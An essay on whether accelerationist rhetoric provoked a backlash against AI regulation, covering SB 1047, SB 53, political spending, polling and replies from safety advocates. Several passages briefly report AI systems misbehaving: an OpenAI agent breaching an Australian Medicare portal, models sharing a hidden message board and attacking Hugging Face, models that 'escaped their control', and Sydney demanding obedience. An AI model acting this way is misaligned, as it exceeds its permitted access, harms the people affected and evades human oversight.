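Labenz has to take this seriously, because he proposes supervising the few companies that can afford frontier models, and he doesn't trust the current government much either. He answers that the world has enough dangerous people that giving everyone unrestricted access to a very powerful model can't work for long.

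People can worry about concentrated power without wanting to go as fast as possible. In April 2026, Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, on an a16z show. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* summarizes Buterin's side as wanting to accelerate more carefully, to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control.

The fear that small concessions lead to bigger ones helps to explain the anger at Taneja's pledge, and that fear had some basis. Two months before the launch, a senior Commerce Department official had said that voluntary commitments could "serve as a bridge to regulation", according to Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023). Labenz saw the pledge as a way to avoid regulation, but the department helping with it hoped it would lead to regulation. An investor who wanted no new rules therefore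 had a reason to refuse even a mild promise, but not to boycott everyone who made it.

Finally, accelerationists defend their combativeness as a cure for pessimism. Andreessen argued in the Twitter discussion that for about 50 years people had given moral credit to those who stop things from happening, and that the world had lost a lot of growth as a result. Beff said he had watched talented friends become depressed about AI, and had heard of suicides. He described e/acc as a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity", designed to spread.

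The vagueness was useful too. Bayeslord said the founders hadn't wanted to write 50,000-word rebuttals, and had found that a movement is harder to attack when it doesn't spell everything out. That may be true, but it also makes the movement harder to reason with. In a post quoted in Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, Verdon described a campaign to fund AI-risk videos as evil. It is hard to see how reading that their opponents are evil would make people less anxious.

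Accelerationists haven't refused to talk to Labenz, however. In October 2025 a16z had him on its podcast, where he argued that AI progress had not stalled. A firm that invests in AI would like that conclusion, so the invitation is weak evidence of how it would receive his call for a pause.

### California and the Trump administration

California's SB 1047 was the first serious test of the backfire argument. The 2024 bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Andreessen Horowitz wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill had caused concern among "nearly every major developer and investor". The firm disclosed that it had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies.

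Some of the campaign against the bill was misleading. *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of it, reports that start-up founders signed a letter claiming developers could go to jail merely for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Wiener called this "categorically false". The same account reports that a16z told President Biden in 2023 that the "black box" problem, our inability to see why models behave as they do, was "resolved". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later retracted the claim. Labenz wanted a pause largely because researchers had not solved that problem.

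The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size, whether or not anyone used them for anything risky. Brice (2024) called the firm's campaign a "winning crusade" in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*. But OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi had also opposed the bill, so it is hard to know how much a16z's efforts mattered. They didn't backfire in the way Labenz expected, at least not that year.

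About five weeks later Donald Trump won the presidential election. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz had endorsed him in July, and the Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked it on his first day in office. Labenz had imagined a government reacting to Andreessen's rhetoric by imposing controls, but voters replaced that government with one closer to Andreessen's views. Few of them can have been voting about AI, so the election explains the result much better than the tone of the online debate does.

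Accelerationists then made a larger demand, with less success. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that part. Republican governors had objected to losing their powers, and children's safety campaigners had also objected. Both groups had reasons to oppose the measure regardless of what accelerationists had written, so the vote doesn't show that their rhetoric backfired.

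In September Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter successor to SB 1047, which he had vetoed. The new law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. On 11 December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but days later New York's governor signed a law similar to California's. Both laws were fairly narrow, closer to Wiblin's keyhole solutions than to a crackdown. By defeating SB 1047, its opponents had got a year's delay and a milder law.

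### Money on both sides

a16z soon backed its rhetoric with money. In December 2023, two months after the manifesto, Horowitz announced that the firm would donate to politicians who supported "an optimistic technology-enabled future" and oppose those who wanted to choke off important technologies. In August 2025, the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, in February 2026.

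Weeks later, Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) described conflicting worldviews within the industry as well as competing interests. The conflict was a backlash of a kind, since accelerationists now had a well-funded opponent within their own industry. But a committee with $100 million would give its opponents a reason to organise even if its rhetoric were polite. The same people supplied both the insults and the money, so nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the two.

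### Public opinion and the backlash of 2026

Labenz was right that the public was uneasy, but the manifesto didn't cause their unease. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, two months before Andreessen published the manifesto. In 2025 it was 50%. If accelerationist rhetoric frightened or reassured people, the effect was too small to show in these figures.

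Labenz compared AI regulation to legalising cannabis, which wins easily when states put it to a popular vote. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety even if these slowed development, which supports the comparison. But Congress left the federal ban on cannabis in place for more than a decade while most Americans supported legalisation, so a majority view can lose for a long time to a minority with money and a clear goal if most of its supporters don't care very much.

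By 2026 some people cared a great deal. Qureshi (2026) interviewed the writer Jasmine Sun for 80,000 Hours in June about "AI populists", who see AI as another way for corporate elites to gain power at everyone else's expense. They had mostly protested and voted against data centres, but someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and someone had shot at the home of a politician who had supported a data centre. Sun expects the anger to continue until people feel they will share in the gains from AI. Billionaires who describe caution as murder may well add to this resentment, but people can also object to a local data centre without having heard of e/acc.

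Smaller incidents of the sort Wiblin had worried about also occurred. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the breach "completely unacceptable". Information Age reported in November that the country was planning new controls (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). This supports Wiblin's view that accidents lead to regulation, but it is much less clear that any of the rules accelerationists had defeated would have prevented the breach.

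In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the most drastic American proposal so far. It would outlaw AI far more capable than humans, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Reason argued in November that it would make some existing AI illegal (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*). The bill is the heavy and possibly clumsy regulation that Labenz warned accelerationists about, but Congress hasn't passed it. Sanders also criticized billionaires long before any of them wrote manifestos about AI, so he may have proposed it even without their rhetoric.

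The Democrats won the midterm elections that November, and Reuters reported that investors feared they would slow data centre construction (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*). Casar has since called for the new Congress to prioritise a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. Labenz's prediction could still come true in that Congress, three years after he made it. But the new members will also be thinking about data centres, AI accidents and their own donors, so it would be hard to show that the language of 2023 had changed anyone's vote.

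## How do AI safety advocates answer?

Hardly anyone on the safety side answered Labenz directly. 80,000 Hours announced the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he could expect a sympathetic audience, but the post still had no comments in December 2025. The closest thing to a reply came from Wiblin during the interview. Zvi Mowshowitz has been debating AI with Labenz for years and made his tenth appearance on The Cognitive Revolution in *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, but he doesn't seem to have written a response to this episode. Most of the other relevant arguments come from people who weren't responding to Labenz.

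### Curiosity and old grudges

Wiblin agreed with Labenz about the tone of the debate. He said it was easy to find people on Twitter who shared his views on AI but were hostile, oversimplified things and assumed the worst of their opponents. He admitted that listeners could find plenty of rude and snarky posts of his own. He advised people to post less in anger and to be curious about what others think. He also found it fascinating that no other issue in his lifetime had so divided the people who usually think the way he does.

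Labenz tries to be earnest, and even named his first son Ernest, but he still courts attention a little. He had recently opened a Twitter thread with "Did I get Sam Altman fired??" and then immediately said he didn't think so.

This is good advice for individuals, but it probably won't change the debate much. If Wiblin is right that Twitter drives away people who dislike shouting, the listeners most likely to follow his advice were already leaving.

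In July 2023, six months before the episode came out, Mowshowitz said in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz* that he was effectively an accelerationist about nearly everything except AI and risky biological research. He respected accelerationists who admit that AI could kill everyone but think delay would make things worse. They argue, for example, that a careless developer might build very powerful AI first if careful ones wait, or that researchers might only learn to make it safe once they are close to building it. He thought these arguments were reasonable but outweighed.

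He prefers to call his side "the worried" rather than "doomers", and said that a 10% chance of catastrophe is "worried enough". By that standard Labenz is one of the worried, since the lowest estimate he gives is 10%.

Mowshowitz had less patience with people in AI ethics who call talk of extinction a distraction. He told Labenz that this was a fight only because they chose to make it one. Methods that keep AI under human control should also stop it from manipulating its users or spreading misinformation, so both they and safety advocates would gain from the work. But he also said that people have limited attention and that he knew which problem he would put first. The two groups therefore compete for attention, even if their technical work overlaps.

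The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety is older than the one Labenz was describing. Häggström (2024) recalls a November 2022 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just started a year at OpenAI working on safety. Aaronson said that months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström thinks this overstates the hostility, but by less than he would like.

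Aaronson spoke a couple of weeks before ChatGPT came out, so the government attention that Labenz blamed for the accelerationist split can't explain the one Aaronson described. The two communities split largely over which harms to put first. Labenz's remedy is a more accurate picture of what AI can do, but that might not settle that kind of disagreement.

### The case for alarm

Labenz disliked attacks that called Altman a mass murderer, but he respected Erik Hoel's defence of alarm. He was probably thinking of *I am Bing, and I am evil*, which Hoel wrote for The Intrinsic Perspective in February 2023 after Microsoft released a chatbot that called itself Sydney. The chatbot had told one user, "You have to obey me, because I am your master."

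Hoel was angry that Microsoft had connected something as erratic as Sydney to the internet to show off a demo, though he didn't think it was capable enough to threaten the world. He also thought companies had no right to decide whether humanity should have a rival species, and compared them to Neanderthals welcoming *Homo sapiens* into their camp.

He argued that people never deal with a threat to the whole species until they get worked up about it. He gave humanity "solid Ds", which are passing grades, for its handling of nuclear weapons and climate change. Someone who understood climate change in 1970, he argued, would have been right to campaign even with no workable plan and many reasons to think countries would never cooperate. Safety advocates had instead been asking AI companies very politely to keep humans alive, which he thought was about as effective as politely asking Exxon to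 stop drilling. He told them to throw soup at OpenAI's doors, but he rejected violence as immoral and certain to backfire.

Hoel thought this could work because only a few rich companies could afford to build frontier AI. Labenz gives the same reason for regulating only the most powerful systems. In a follow-up in The Intrinsic Perspective, *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person*, Hoel offered readers talking points.

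However, Hoel's essay fits badly with Labenz's own work. Labenz says a scout should be accurate above all else, while Hoel accepted that early activism always involves exaggeration and misunderstandings of the technology. Hoel also welcomed arguments about chatbots' political opinions because they create "more outrage and possible oversight".

Hoel also wrote that if Altman's bet on AI goes wrong, "you and everyone you know dies". That is close to the language Labenz dislikes, but Hoel added that Altman probably believes he is doing the right thing. So people can warn that a project may kill everyone without calling the person running it a murderer.

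Labenz accepted that people like Hoel have a role. He compared himself to an army scout, who gives the generals the clearest picture he can, while someone else has to recruit and rally support. He called the combined effect of campaigners on both sides a "Moloch problem", a situation in which choices that make sense individually together produce something nobody wants. Each person who raises an alarm gets attention, but everyone has to put up with a nastier debate.

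Wiblin objects that about 90% of aggressive posts reach only people already absorbed in the subject. This objection applies less to Hoel's soup and petitions, which might reach people who have never thought about AI, than to insults on Twitter.

But neither man had any evidence about which messages persuade people. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the calm statement on extinction in May 2023, but the much more alarming pause letter had come out two months earlier and may have made the statement easier to sign.

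### Does neutrality help the builders?

A harder objection is that AI companies don't need anyone's agreement to train their next model, while stopping them would take a law or a deal between rivals. If everyone put off taking sides, the companies would carry on and the people trying to stop them would lose their supporters. Hoel similarly wrote that there were "currently no brakes at all".

Labenz can answer that he is neutral between the camps but not about what companies should do, since he expected to endorse a pause after one more generation of models. That reply is fair but incomplete, because a pause needs legislators to vote for it and campaigners to pressure them, and those people will look a lot like a camp. He accepts this to some extent, since he has talked about chaining himself to a fence.

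Scouts also depend on the companies they report on. In his August 2026 conversation with Mowshowitz on The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz said auditors had told him for years that their top priority had to be getting invited back. OpenAI had dropped Labenz himself from its testing programme for talking to outsiders. Mowshowitz was more optimistic. He argued that nobody can fake a safety evaluation for long, because if a company reports good honesty scores for a model that lies, people on Twitter will notice within 48 hours.

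That works for faults that users can see, but some of the worst faults happen before a model is released, when no user could spot them. That same month, Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The company discovered this only after one of its models attacked Hugging Face.

Safety advocates who take jobs at AI companies face a similar problem, because they may end up helping to build what they fear. In the podcast episode *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, Mowshowitz said he felt "very, very strongly" that 80,000 Hours' guidelines on working at AI labs were wrong.

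Taking a side also has drawbacks. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse told Labenz in their 2024 interview, which The Cognitive Revolution republished, that she had recently removed the pause emoji from her Twitter name and that several people had written to her anonymously to ask where it was. She had come to doubt the pause because training kept getting cheaper. She worried that by the end of a long pause anybody might be able to build dangerous AI, whereas at the time only a few companies could, and some of them might do it safely.

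She said she would feel much less anxious if governments shut everything down tomorrow, but that this didn't make it a good idea. She still wanted to slow AI down and hoped somebody would persuade her that a pause could work. Labenz wants to encourage this kind of honest doubt, which is harder to express when people check your emoji to see which side you're on.

### Tegmark's two camps

In 2025 Max Tegmark, who had helped organise the 2023 pause letter, asked safety advocates to say which of two camps they were in. He described Camp A as people who think superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans, is inevitable and want their own company or country to build it first, and safely. People in Camp B don't want anyone to race to build it.

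Tegmark thinks the distinction matters because the two camps want different laws. Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for medicines. Members of both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but a new statement calling for a ban on superintelligence separated them. Tegmark offered it to the heads of all the leading American AI companies, and none signed.

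Like Labenz, Tegmark was tired of a crude division. He said people kept asking him whether he was "a boomer or a doomer". But he replaced it with another two-way division, and some safety advocates objected that his title and framing would deepen the polarisation he described. One suggested that people argue about specific beliefs and try not to build their identities around them. Another, whose position doesn't fit neatly into either camp, thought safety advocates should work for a global agreement while also preparing for a rushed race, and that a relatively responsible company shouldn't stop by itself.

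Tegmark's defenders saw little value in moderation. One said that he disliked polarisation, but that he also didn't want everyone he loved to be killed, and that people sometimes have to fight hard or even shame others. Another wanted people to stop calling the race to superintelligence "just a view", and compared its supporters to the statisticians who denied that smoking causes cancer. The comparison assumes that the evidence on AI is as good as the evidence on tobacco, and most of the dispute is about whether it is.

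A poll of 39 Effective Altruism Forum users suggests that opinions are too varied to fit into two camps. 13% never wanted human-level AI, 26% wanted some kind of pause immediately, and 21% wanted one if a particular event happened or AI crossed a certain threshold. Another 31% preferred other regulation. Labenz would fit best with those who wanted a conditional pause. The poll was tiny, and one critic pointed out that it left out the people who control most of the movement's money.

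The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks culture explains more of this kind of quarrel than policy does. While discussing a pause activist's criticism in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he wrote that he too would like AI development to go more slowly. He mentioned safety researchers who pay for ChatGPT, which brings OpenAI a negligible amount of money.

This may be true of many arguments between individuals, but it doesn't explain why company heads who signed a warning about extinction wouldn't sign a ban. Tegmark's question is more useful for finding out which laws somebody would support than for deciding whom to trust. People can also answer it without joining a side.

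### Had safety advocates already won?

In 2024, Labenz surprised Hastings-Woodhouse by telling her that AI safety advocates had "basically" won the first phase of the AI story. Many people called them wrong and stupid, and they felt they were losing, but he thought they had been right and ahead of everyone else. He argued that they could never have prevented AI altogether, because somebody was bound to find an algorithm that worked once the world had enough data and computing power. But they could influence the people in charge, and the leaders of all the major labs had engaged seriously with their arguments. He could easily imagine much less thoughtful people in those jobs.

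He made an exception for OpenAI, which he said was becoming a real cause for concern. Safety staff had been leaving, and the company had used agreements that stopped former employees from criticising it. *AI 63 Introducing Alpha Fold 3*, a May 2024 issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, had also carried an item headed "Major labs fail to honor their commitments". Hastings-Woodhouse agreed that things could be worse, and was amazed that ideas from a few blogs had reached the British prime minister. But she still saw a "crazy out of control race" between companies.

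The labs' later promises give Labenz some support, since companies whose leaders had never taken safety arguments seriously would be unlikely to put such promises in writing. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted several of the promises in an open letter to Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, which Mowshowitz reproduced in August 2026. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures. In 2025, Meta and OpenAI each promised to stop developing a model that reached a "critical" level of danger until they could make it safe.

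Sanders wanted the three companies to keep their promise to pause, because models from all three had escaped their control. OpenAI had just decided that its new Astra model reached the critical threshold. It locked the model down and took extra precautions, and Mowshowitz was glad that the company was deliberately slowing down. But OpenAI wasn't interested in a long pause, and Altman still intended to release Astra soon. The promise affected what OpenAI did, though much less than Sanders wanted.

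OpenAI's staffing looks worse. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation estimated that about 20 of the company's more than 1,000 researchers, or less than 2%, were working on how to control AI that improves itself. In 2023, OpenAI had promised safety research a fifth of its computing power. A share of researchers isn't directly comparable to a share of computing power, and Shavit was counting only one kind of safety work, but he thought that it was the most critical kind and that the company had long talked about expanding it without doing so.

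Many people inside the industry were worried. Some had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for the means to slow AI development later if necessary. One signatory, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%. Samuel Hammond, who defended the letter, said the companies felt trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would be better off if all slowed down but none wanted to go first. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagreed, arguing that the danger was now so great that a company should stop even if its rivals didn't. Mowshowitz wasn't ready to call for a company to stop alone.

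Safety advocates did persuade many influential people, but Labenz gave too much weight to what lab leaders believe. A leader who fears AI can still race to build it if he fears his rivals more. Some leaders may have started racing because they took the safety arguments seriously and wanted careful people to build powerful AI first. Labenz raised this possibility himself in 2023, when he introduced his interview with Mowshowitz by asking whether the safety movement had been a huge success or had merely sped AI up.

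*How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* is more pessimistic, arguing that safety advocates are losing ground to companies' token gestures towards safety and should prepare plans for when a disaster suddenly changes what is politically possible. OpenAI's lockdown of Astra was more than a token gesture, but it came only after one of the company's models had attacked another business.

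Labenz also told Hastings-Woodhouse that "AI safety respectability politics" was dead. He remembered how hard safety advocates had once tried not to sound crazy, for fear of discrediting the field. After Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* about being willing to use airstrikes to enforce a shutdown, Labenz thought they could stop worrying about saying the wrong thing.

This is true of what people can say in public, but individuals may still have something to lose. Tegmark said that somebody at a top AI company would have signed the 2025 statement if he hadn't feared for his career. An OpenAI employee replied that colleagues could sign without repercussions and that he knew of nobody who had got into trouble for supporting SB 1047.

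The movement also has a new audience. In March 2026, protesters rallied outside Anthropic's San Francisco office against the AI race, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. This audience won't need convincing that worrying about AI is respectable, but a movement that calls people murderers may still put them off.
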